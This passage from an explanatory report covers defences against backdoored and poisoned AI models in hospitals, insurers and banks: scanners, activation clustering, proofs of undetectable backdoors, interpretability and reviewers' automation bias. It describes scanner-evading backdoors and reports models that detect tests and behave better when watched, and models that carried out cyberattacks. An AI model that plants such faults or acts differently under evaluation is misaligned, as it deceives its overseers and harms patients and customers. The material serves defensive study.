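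A simple model is therefore no protection by itself. People can inspect every weight in a linear model, but this one had at least 1,632 inputs: 17 measurements for each of 48 hours, plus a marker for each measurement showing whether it was blank. A points score based on ten facts would give an attacker far less room to hide a fault, and its owner would notice if a blank field earned points.

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in four language models that use clinical notes to predict whether a patient will die. When a note contained the trigger, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 88% to 91% of cases. On clean notes, the probability that a model gave a random patient who died a higher risk than a random survivor changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. Lyu and colleagues altered the training procedure as well as the data, so the result applies to a dishonest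 or compromised supplier, not to an outsider who can only plant records.

An outsider has little to gain from a false prediction of survival in intensive care. But if a model's scores of how ill patients are were used to set payments, any provider that knew the trigger for a backdoor could make money from it. If the trigger were a blank field, it would also be easier to excuse than a false diagnosis code.

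### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where each dataset and base model came from, when the developer obtained it, who could have changed it and how it was filtered. A buyer can use the record to reject sources with a bad history and to identify which of its products are affected if a dataset turns out to be poisoned.

Records are most useful when the dataset is small enough to check against them. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records and an attacker has altered 40 of them, the same 0.4% that was enough for Joe and colleagues' attack. If staff compare 750 randomly chosen records with the original charts, they have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered record (1 − 0.996⁷⁵⁰). They should notice the alteration if the patient is listed as dead in the training data but alive in the chart. This method is impractical for web text. If documents average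 1,000 tokens, the largest model in Souly and colleagues' tests trained on about 260 million documents, and a reviewer would have to read around three million to have the same chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned documents.

An accurate record can also fail to reveal poisoned text. For example, an entry saying that text came from a public web crawl is accurate whether the text is a planted comment or an honest one. Filters work better on some kinds of poison than others. When Graf and colleagues used software to rewrite the training text, as some developers do, the rewriting removed planted nonsense but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

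### Signed models

A supplier can calculate a hash of its model file and sign the hash with a secret key. The buyer recalculates the hash and checks the signature before installing the file. The check fails if anyone has altered even one weight since the supplier signed, so it would detect a change to 1.1% of the weights made by a third party on the way to the hospital.

A signature can't reveal a fault that was already in the model when it was signed. All the poisoned models in Souly and colleagues' experiments would have passed a signature check, because they were poisoned during training. A signature also covers only one step in the chain. When one company adapts another's model, it should check the original developer's signature before it begins and sign its own version afterwards. Otherwise, it may vouch for a file that somebody had already changed. An insider with access to the signing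 key can defeat the check.

### Trigger searches

Testing a model on cases the developer kept out of training will almost never find a backdoor. If a trigger occurs by chance in one record in a million, a test on 10,000 records has about a 1% chance of including it. Trying every possible trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion ordered triples.

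Scanners can narrow the search for backdoors in a language model. The model may have memorised some of its poisoned examples, so a scanner gets it to produce text, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether those strings change its behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner of this kind detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result for a tool that works without information about the trigger or the attacker's goal. But with only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

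Trigger scanners have nothing to find when the fault has no trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released scanner on 18 models that had been poisoned to give biased answers to a whole type of task. The scanner flagged none of them, and its typical score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for clean ones. The text it extracted from all 18 models did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person who read that text might have noticed a problem. The medical falsehoods that Alber and colleagues planted had no trigger either, so a clean scan gives a hospital little assurance that a model is free of such falsehoods.

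A model's random outputs can contain very little evidence of a planted fault. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which only one of 512 random outputs from a backdoored model was related to the planted behaviour. It stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal response to it with another model's, but a tester reading 512 unmarked texts could easily have missed it.

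Attackers can also adapt to the scanner. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the attacker designed the backdoor to avoid this scan, the method found 0 of 16. A buyer should ask whether a scanner's test results include attackers who knew about the scanner. There are also mathematical proofs about whether some backdoors can be found at all.

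### Activation-based detection

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce while it processes an input. Poisoned examples often produce different activations from genuine ones, even when the network gives both the same label. One detection method, activation clustering, divides the training examples with a given label into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group if it is suspiciously small.

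In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (September 2026), Tamang tested this on small chest X-rays and a standard set of everyday photographs. The trigger was a small bright square in the corner of the image. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Images | Training images poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images caught by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
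| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Photographs | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| Photographs | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Photographs | 10% | 97.2% | 0% |

The attack needed only about 47 altered X-rays out of 4,708 to succeed almost every time, and clustering found nearly all of them. In the last row, the attack worked and the detector found nothing. Tamang's likely explanation is the rule about group size, under which the software flags a group only if it makes up at most 35% of its class. If p is the poisoned share of the whole dataset and q is the share that originally had the attacker's chosen label, the poisoned share of that class is

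p / (q + p)

The photographs had ten equal classes, so 10% poisoning gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10) = 50%, well over the limit. The figure for the X-rays was 28%. Tamang also ran a second detector, which looks for examples that stand out in the direction where activations vary most. It did little better than chance in the same case, so combining the two detectors didn't help. Tamang could not explain why the second detector did so poorly.

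Clustering also raised false alarms on unpoisoned photographs. In two of five runs, it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images, more than 1,400 each time. It raised none on clean X-rays. The near-perfect medical results are encouraging, but the test was easy because the X-rays were only 28 pixels wide, far smaller than those hospitals use, and Tamang did not test triggers designed to evade detection.

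The method also needs the model's weights and its whole training set. A hospital that buys a classifier rather than training its own usually has neither, so the supplier or an independent laboratory would have to run the check.

Other methods monitor a model's activations while it is in use, so they don't need the training set. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors could detect when deliberately backdoored language models were about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a detector that checks whether a model's attention, the mechanism that weighs the words in a text against each other, shifts to the trigger. Detecting a trigger is easier than disabling it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers found internal features that separated prompts with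 the trigger from others almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control what the model did next. An agency could use such features to decide when to send a case to a person, but it shouldn't assume that switching them off would remove the fault.

### Retraining

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but the effect varies. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. It barely changed the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's failure rate was 92.0% after the first stage of further clean training and 92.7% after the last.

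Graf and colleagues planted a different fault, a preference for one company over its rival, and got a more hopeful result. Later training left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model but under 15% in one about ten times larger. In Hu and colleagues' tests, however, larger models kept more of the fault. A plausible reason for the difference is that clean examples involve the same sort of judgement as a general preference, so training on them can correct it. Clean examples never contain a trigger, so training on them does not push the model to unlearn its response to one. If so, routine retraining is least reliable against faults that depend on a trigger, which are also the hardest to find.

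*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more targeted method that removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger, though this was shown only in the models its developers tested. Retraining can also do harm. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which adapting a model triggered its backdoor, so an organisation should repeat its other checks after retraining.

The surest remedy is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model from scratch, but this works only if someone has found them all. Retraining is realistic for an X-ray classifier trained on a few thousand images, but rarely for a large language model, where a buyer would have to wait for the supplier to do it.

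### Contract terms

A contract can't detect a backdoor, but it can give the buyer the access that the other checks need. Before signing, a buyer should ask for:

- the provenance record, including the name and version of every base model
- a signature for each release, and notice before any change to the weights
- access to the weights and training data for the buyer or an independent laboratory
- the results of backdoor tests, including tests against attackers who knew the detection method
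- prompt warning if the supplier learns that a source was poisoned, and a way to return to an earlier version.

Suppliers may refuse to hand over training data, sometimes for good reasons such as patients' privacy. A laboratory can meet that objection by examining the data on the supplier's premises. A supplier that built on somebody else's model may not know what data that model was trained on. Its promise that the data are clean is then worth only the compensation it would owe if the promise were false, and that would be paid only after harm had occurred and someone had traced it to the model.

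A small hospital is unlikely to get a supplier to accept all these terms on its own. But hospitals that depend on the same supplier could negotiate together and share the cost of one thorough independent test. This would be more useful than hundreds of hospitals each checking that the model scores well on ordinary patients.

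## Judging what tests and inspection of a model's internals can prove

Hospitals that share an independent test still have to interpret its result. Suppose a laboratory runs a model on 3,000 ordinary scans and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The laboratory can work out which error rate would give a clean result only 5% of the time. For n trials,

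(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It lets the laboratory say with 95% confidence that the model gets fewer than about 0.1% of such scans wrong.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits the result | Failures in a million cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
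| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the laboratory would need about 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1% claim.

The buyer also needs to know how many times the supplier ran the test. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. A supplier that runs 20 such tests, each on fresh cases, has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one result with no failures, and it could show the buyer only that one. A laboratory that picks its own cases and reports every run avoids this problem.

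### When somebody else chooses the cases

The rule of three covers only cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The bank checks the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company has built in a backdoor that makes the model approve any loan if the applicant changes a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company then charges borrowers to tell them which changes to make.

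A test on ordinary applications will almost never include the trigger, but a borrower who buys the changes gets a loan every time. The bank's estimate of its error rate on honest applications would be correct but wouldn't help predict the losses.

The laboratory can also attack the model and count each attack as a trial. If 3,000 attacks all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of further attacks produced in the same way. That bound doesn't cover techniques the laboratory didn't think of. The attacks also have to be independent, but automated attack tools tend to reword the same few tricks. If the 3,000 attacks were versions of ten tricks, the result is closer to ten trials than to 3,000. After ten independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

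### What a known mechanism adds

An engineer who tests a steel beam can predict how it will behave under loads that nobody has tried. A beam resting on two supports, with a weight in the middle, sags by

load × length³ / (48 × E × I)

where E is the stiffness of the steel and I depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. A few measurements confirm E, and the formula then covers every load up to the point where the steel starts to bend permanently. It also covers people who want the beam to fail. They can add more weight, but they can't find a special ten-kilogram weight that brings down a beam built to hold ten tonnes.

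Ordinary software can allow something similar. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* explains that reviewers of critical software can go through every path in the code, or prove it behaves correctly, but have much less ability to do this with neural networks. A readable points score also allows this kind of assurance. The benefits agency whose claimants could remove at most six points by lying knew this limit held for every possible claim without testing any.

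No formula extends a deep network's test results to inputs that weren't tested. Finlayson and colleagues' classifier was highly accurate on ordinary retina photographs, yet changes that are hard to see fooled it every time. Certified robustness is a partial exception because it covers untested changes to an input, but usually only tiny ones.

The owner knows how a network performed on the test cases, but can't say how different a new case has to be before that result stops applying. This is the main drawback of not understanding how the network reaches its outputs.

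### How researchers look inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the missing explanation by studying a network's internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

The simplest tool is a probe, which looks for one known concept in a network's activations. To build a probe for instructions hidden in documents, a researcher could:

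1. run the network on many documents that contain such instructions and many that don't
2. average the activations for each group
3. subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction, w
4. score each new document by w · a, meaning multiply each of its activations by the matching number in w and add up the results.

A high score means that the activations resemble those produced by documents with hidden instructions, but it doesn't show that the network uses this information. Barez and colleagues caution researchers to consider what they can legitimately conclude from the presence of information in a network.

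A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Feature dictionaries are meant to find concepts that nobody specified. Researchers need them because single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A second, smaller network learns a long list of such patterns, d₁ to dₖ, and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them:

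a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Most of the f values are zero for any one input. Researchers name d₁ by looking at which texts or images produce a high f₁.

The names researchers give to features can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten reports that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. Different teams that made dictionaries for the same model got different results. Barez and colleagues list such instability among the method's known failures, since retraining a dictionary from a different random start can change it. They also discuss whether the evidence can single out one explanation among several. Two auditors could therefore give convincing but conflicting explanations of why the same insurance model approved a claim.

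Interventions help to decide between such accounts. A researcher changes some activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If a feature labelled "tumour" drives a scan's score, reducing that feature's activation should lower the score. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the changed activations affect the output. But like any other test, an intervention covers only the scans the researcher runs it on, and a manipulator can choose a different one.

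*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards a close match, on the reasoning that the second copy can succeed only if the text contains real information.

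The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The Anthropic researchers found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, and checked important findings by other methods. Auditors should do the same, because a wrong description can still sound right.

### How much of a network people can read

Two of the leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe choosing practical safety problems and measuring progress by results on them. The team had spent much of 2024 on feature dictionaries. It had expected classifiers built from them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did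 not. The team still values dictionaries for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to focus on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into parts that people could interpret, but it now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

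One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than Anthropic's earlier models. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agency that buys an AI agent and checks it by reading its reasoning may therefore catch less after an upgrade, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

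Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, and some researchers have become more hopeful. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argued that networks are much easier to read than most of the field had believed. For example, Cammarata thinks one neuron in an image network detects pointed shapes, which would explain why it responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, a mixture that had looked arbitrary.

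Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, he separately counted the two directions in which each neuron can respond. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimate that about 90% of these directions have one main job and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

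Other researchers dispute how much this changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but points out that the figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning might do something harmful in combination with another. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more.

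Even if the 70% figure is right, it leaves about 92,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL without one main meaning, and a planted fault might need only a few of them. Explaining most of a model can be very useful to someone trying to improve it, but it doesn't give a buyer worried about sabotage a proportionate level of assurance. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

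### What inspection has found

Even a partial understanding of a model's internals has exposed faults that ordinary tests would probably have missed. OpenAI describes an image network that distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the food around them. It associated noodles with woks, and adding noodles to the corner of a frying pan picture fooled it 45% of the time. Other changes that people designed after studying the network worked up to 93% of the time. Random test photographs would rarely include a frying pan with noodles in the corner. A laboratory testing a medical classifier could likewise inspect its internals to choose which altered scans to try.

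Inspection has also shown that some test results were better than they should have been. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 found no misaligned behaviour, which was an unexpected improvement, but the model had become better at detecting when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with detecting tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. By the rule of three, a clean result on 3,000 tests would have suggested a rate below 0.1%. The rule gives the wrong answer if the model can distinguish tests from real use, because the tests are then not a fair sample.

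Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions of its activations. These similarly indicated that the model had identified some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. An insurer that tests a claims agent should therefore use realistic claims and submit them in the same format and through the same channel as real ones.

Inspection has been less successful at giving warning. Some of Anthropic's models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and the company's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic reports that its investigation found no single root cause, although biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with a deliberate mistake in the setup that leaves no permitted solution. Anthropic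 had complete access to the models and some of the world's best-equipped investigators, both of which a hospital that buys a model from someone else will usually lack.

A buyer can measure a team of inspectors' skill by giving them models with known faults. In an exercise like this run by Anthropic, one group trained a model with a hidden defect, and four other teams, who didn't know what the defect was, had to find the cause of the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a similar task to AI agents. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations did better than those that couldn't, and could succeed even without seeing its training data.

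The rule of three applies to these exercises too. If inspectors find all of ten planted faults, they might still miss up to 26% of similar ones. Lowering that limit to about 3% would require planting 100 faults and finding them all. The buyer would still learn little from the result about faults designed to defeat inspection.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can defeat every practical test. In their definition, whoever holds a secret key can take any input, change it slightly and get the output they want. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

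| Pr(D flags a backdoored model) − Pr(D flags a clean model) |

is negligible. "Efficient" roughly means that the test finishes in a practical amount of time, even for large models. A test that flagged 99% of such backdoored models would therefore also have to flag about 99% of clean ones, which makes it useless.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two separate results. The first is that a backdoor can be planted in any classifier without being detectable by an auditor with black-box access, who sees only inputs and outputs. Even if the auditor can query both the original model and the backdoored one, they can't feasibly find a single input on which the two give different answers. An auditor who has seen some working triggers still can't make a new one. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as banks and software companies already do. It doesn't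 show that the backdoor would stay hidden from an auditor who can read the model's weights.

The second result does cover white-box access, but only for two kinds of simple model, those built with random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest supplier uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs. Even a buyer who examines the weights, the training data and the random numbers has no efficient way to detect the tampering.

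This proof assumes that nobody can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems. For random Fourier features, these are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer network, the problem is to find a small, tightly connected group hidden in a large random network of connections. Most cryptographers believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

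Goldwasser and colleagues have not shown that the same is true of a modern medical image network or language model, or that anyone has sold a product with such a backdoor. But they have shown that white-box access isn't always enough, so a buyer can't assume that a future scanner will detect every backdoor in every kind of model.

The work of Goldwasser and colleagues also implies that a supplier could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input can be changed slightly to fool it. Retraining might not help either, because they showed that signature-based backdoors can survive the usual method of adjusting weights.

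### Backdoors that a defender can reconstruct

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result about data poisoning. He considered a backdoor in which a secret rule, V, determines which inputs are triggers. V might be as simple as "the text contains this word", or it might depend on writing style. Blocking one trigger at a time won't stop an attacker who can keep making new ones, so the defender needs to recover the rule.

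Kaneko's theorem covers attackers who put information about V into the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For a language model, the label is the answer that it learns to give. The proof is short:

1. The attacker labels a set of examples, S, according to V and trains a model on them.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the attacker's answer on new triggers and rarely on anything else.
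3. The trained model is therefore itself a working copy of the secret rule, so the training method must be able to learn V from labelled examples.
4. A defender who has at least as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good copy.

The copy is h(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B indicates whether the trained model gives the attacker's answer on x. If the model fails to give that answer on at most 5% of triggers and gives it on at most 5% of other inputs, h disagrees with V on at most 5% of inputs. The attacker can't prevent this copying by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because then the poisoning won't work.

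Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker used 10,000 triggers. One secret rule depended on the number in one position, and the other combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker, on training examples | Attacker, on new examples | Defender, on new examples |
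|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the model memorised much of its training data but couldn't recognise new triggers, so the attacker had no usable backdoor. Results were similar for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words. The attackers' accuracy was 79% to 90%, and the defenders' was 80% to 88%.

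Getting the labelled triggers is the difficult part in practice. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has them, along with white-box access and knowledge of the training method. In the first experiment, half of all inputs were triggers, but a hospital might never see one. He also tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. It worked well when a trigger consisted of one or two particular strings. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

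Even that test gave the defender an advantage, because the tool was given the malicious answer to look for. An insurer would find it harder to detect a backdoor that approves false claims, because the malicious answer is "approve", which the model also gives to thousands of honest claims.

### Why both proofs hold

Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attackers have different powers. Kaneko's attacker can only plant labelled examples and has to rely on training to teach the model the secret rule, while the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' work controls the training and can put the rule in directly.

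| How the fault gets in | Who could do it | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Anyone who can plant training data | A defender with the weights, the training method and enough labelled triggers can reconstruct the rule |
| Random numbers used in training | Whoever trains the model | In some simple models, no efficient test can detect the fault, even with the weights |
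| Direct changes to the model | The supplier, or anyone who can replace the file | No efficient test can detect some faults from inputs and outputs alone |

The proofs also address different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a buyer can tell that a backdoor exists, while Kaneko asks whether a defender who already has examples of it can work out the rule. Kaneko's theorem would still be true even if a hospital failed for years to notice a backdoor that came from poisoned data.

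The value of white-box access therefore depends on the threat model. If the main worry is outsiders planting false records, access to the weights is valuable, and the organisation should keep every confirmed example of a trigger. If the main worry is a dishonest supplier, access to the finished model may not be enough, and the buyer needs some control over training.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof helps only if the supplier just provides computing power, because a supplier who designs the training method could hide a fault elsewhere. For a small model, it may be simpler to have an independent laboratory repeat the training with its own random numbers, and then use the laboratory's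 copy. This would remove anything the supplier had done to the random numbers or the weights, but not poisoned examples in the data.

### Removing a fault without finding it

A buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, an approach called oblivious defence. Kaneko cites a 2025 paper on it by Goldwasser and others, and considers oblivious defence the natural response when a defender can't get representative examples of the trigger.

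If the bank's dishonest supplier has put the trigger in the last digits of the loan amount, the bank can remove it by rounding every request to the nearest £100 before passing it to the model. The model then receives the same amount whether an applicant asks for £10,037 or £10,000. The bank doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor, and rounding makes little difference to an honest borrower.

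This works only if the bank rounds off the digits that contain the trigger. A supplier who knew about the rounding could put the trigger in the hundreds, or in the applicant's stated income. Goldwasser and colleagues made the same point in 2022 about adding random noise to inputs. The noise can disable a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the trigger needs. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it, and adding enough noise to be safe might make the model useless for honest cases. The buyer should therefore choose these measures after the supplier has delivered the model, and keep the details from the supplier.

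### The comparison with drugs

Some people think this demand for understanding is unreasonable because medicine manages without it, as Alex John London argued about aspirin and lithium. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes a similar comparison with steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them.

Testing AI systems the way we test drugs works well when everybody wants the right answer. A drug trial gives the treatment to a sample of patients, and doctors expect similar results in similar patients, even if nobody can explain the biology. The Swedish breast screening trial tested AI software in the same way. Waiting until someone could explain every weight would have meant going without a system that found a larger share of cancers.

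But a drug trial assumes that nobody is choosing patients in order to make the drug fail. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 1,000, and someone who profits from the harm can identify those patients in advance and make sure they get it. The trial's figure would still be right for patients in general, but it would greatly understate how many people were harmed. An insurer faces the same problem when a billing company discovers a rare weakness in the insurer's model.

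Antibiotics are a closer comparison, because bacteria can become resistant to them. A trial may show that an antibiotic cures nearly everyone, but that result may be out of date ten years later even though the drug hasn't changed. Doctors respond by tracking resistance and keeping some drugs in reserve. But fraud groups can adapt faster than bacteria, which evolve by chance mutation and selection, because they can study a model, share what they learn and switch methods in an afternoon.

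Medicine also has a protection against tampering that deep networks lack. A chemist who doesn't know how lithium affects the brain can still check that a tablet contains the right amount of lithium and no poison, because the composition of a good tablet is known. Nobody has an equivalent description of a good set of weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that for some models no efficient test could make up for the lack of one. Drug regulators inspect factories as well as tablets. If a model's supplier might be dishonest, the only check that works may be a similar inspection of the data, random numbers and training used to produce the model.

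## Reviewing decisions and watching for manipulation in use

A model can still produce wrong outputs in use, even after careful inspection of how the supplier built it. Organisations usually promise that a person will catch these errors, and the law often requires human oversight. Researchers have tested whether people do catch them by showing participants AI advice that the researchers had made wrong on purpose or knew was wrong.

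### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians and final-year students, more than a third of them students, an AI system that labelled recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants heard the same ten recordings in each of four blocks, but the share the system labelled correctly fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

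Half of the participants judged each recording alone before they saw the system's answer. Their unaided accuracy held steady throughout, but their final answers got worse because they gave up correct answers after seeing the system's wrong ones. The researchers had told all participants that the system was 96% accurate in validation, which is the kind of figure a supplier gives a hospital.

Experiments on other tasks found similar effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity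 for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people, and Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, gives the results for cases where the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI product.

| Who, and what they judged | Correct without wrong advice | Correct with wrong advice |
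|---|---|---|
| 259 clinicians, treatments | 62% (no AI) | 50% |
| 44 physicians, diagnoses | 84.9% (sound advice) | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| 416 raters, an AI's mistakes | 36.7% (no assistant) | 20.6% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 79.7% (sound advice) | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 82.3% (sound advice) | 45.5% |

The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% alone and 61.7% or 64.5% with an assistant, because the assistants helped when the AI was right. An organisation that measures only overall accuracy would therefore miss the problem in cases where the AI is wrong, which are the only cases a manipulator cares about. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 225 physicians' rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to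 49% when the assistant was set up to work against them.

Bankers and recruiters did no better than doctors. The 1,411 whom Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk do reoffend. Rare disagreement doesn't by itself prove that officials are rubber-stamping, since they may have good reason to agree with most of the low ratings, but it makes it unlikely that they are catching many errors.

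However, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which child protection workers saw a risk score while deciding which cases to investigate. They didn't follow the scores mechanically, and child injury admissions fell by 21%. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 0.2% of observations. That percentage includes observations where the AI was right, so it would be low for any system that seldom made mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% in another pathology study, where the harm appeared to be worse under time pressure. None of these studies involved anyone deliberately trying to make the system fail.

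Caseworkers' habits can also make manipulation easier. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores. If fraud investigators do the same, someone with a high score may only need to lower it to the middle of the range to avoid scrutiny.

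How much a reviewer can add depends on the attack. Changing an image by a few grey levels can fool a network but not a radiologist, so the radiologist's own reading is valuable as long as they don't abandon it. A forged letter or an invented test result can fool both the system and the reviewer, because both rely on the same false evidence.

### Forms of review that do better

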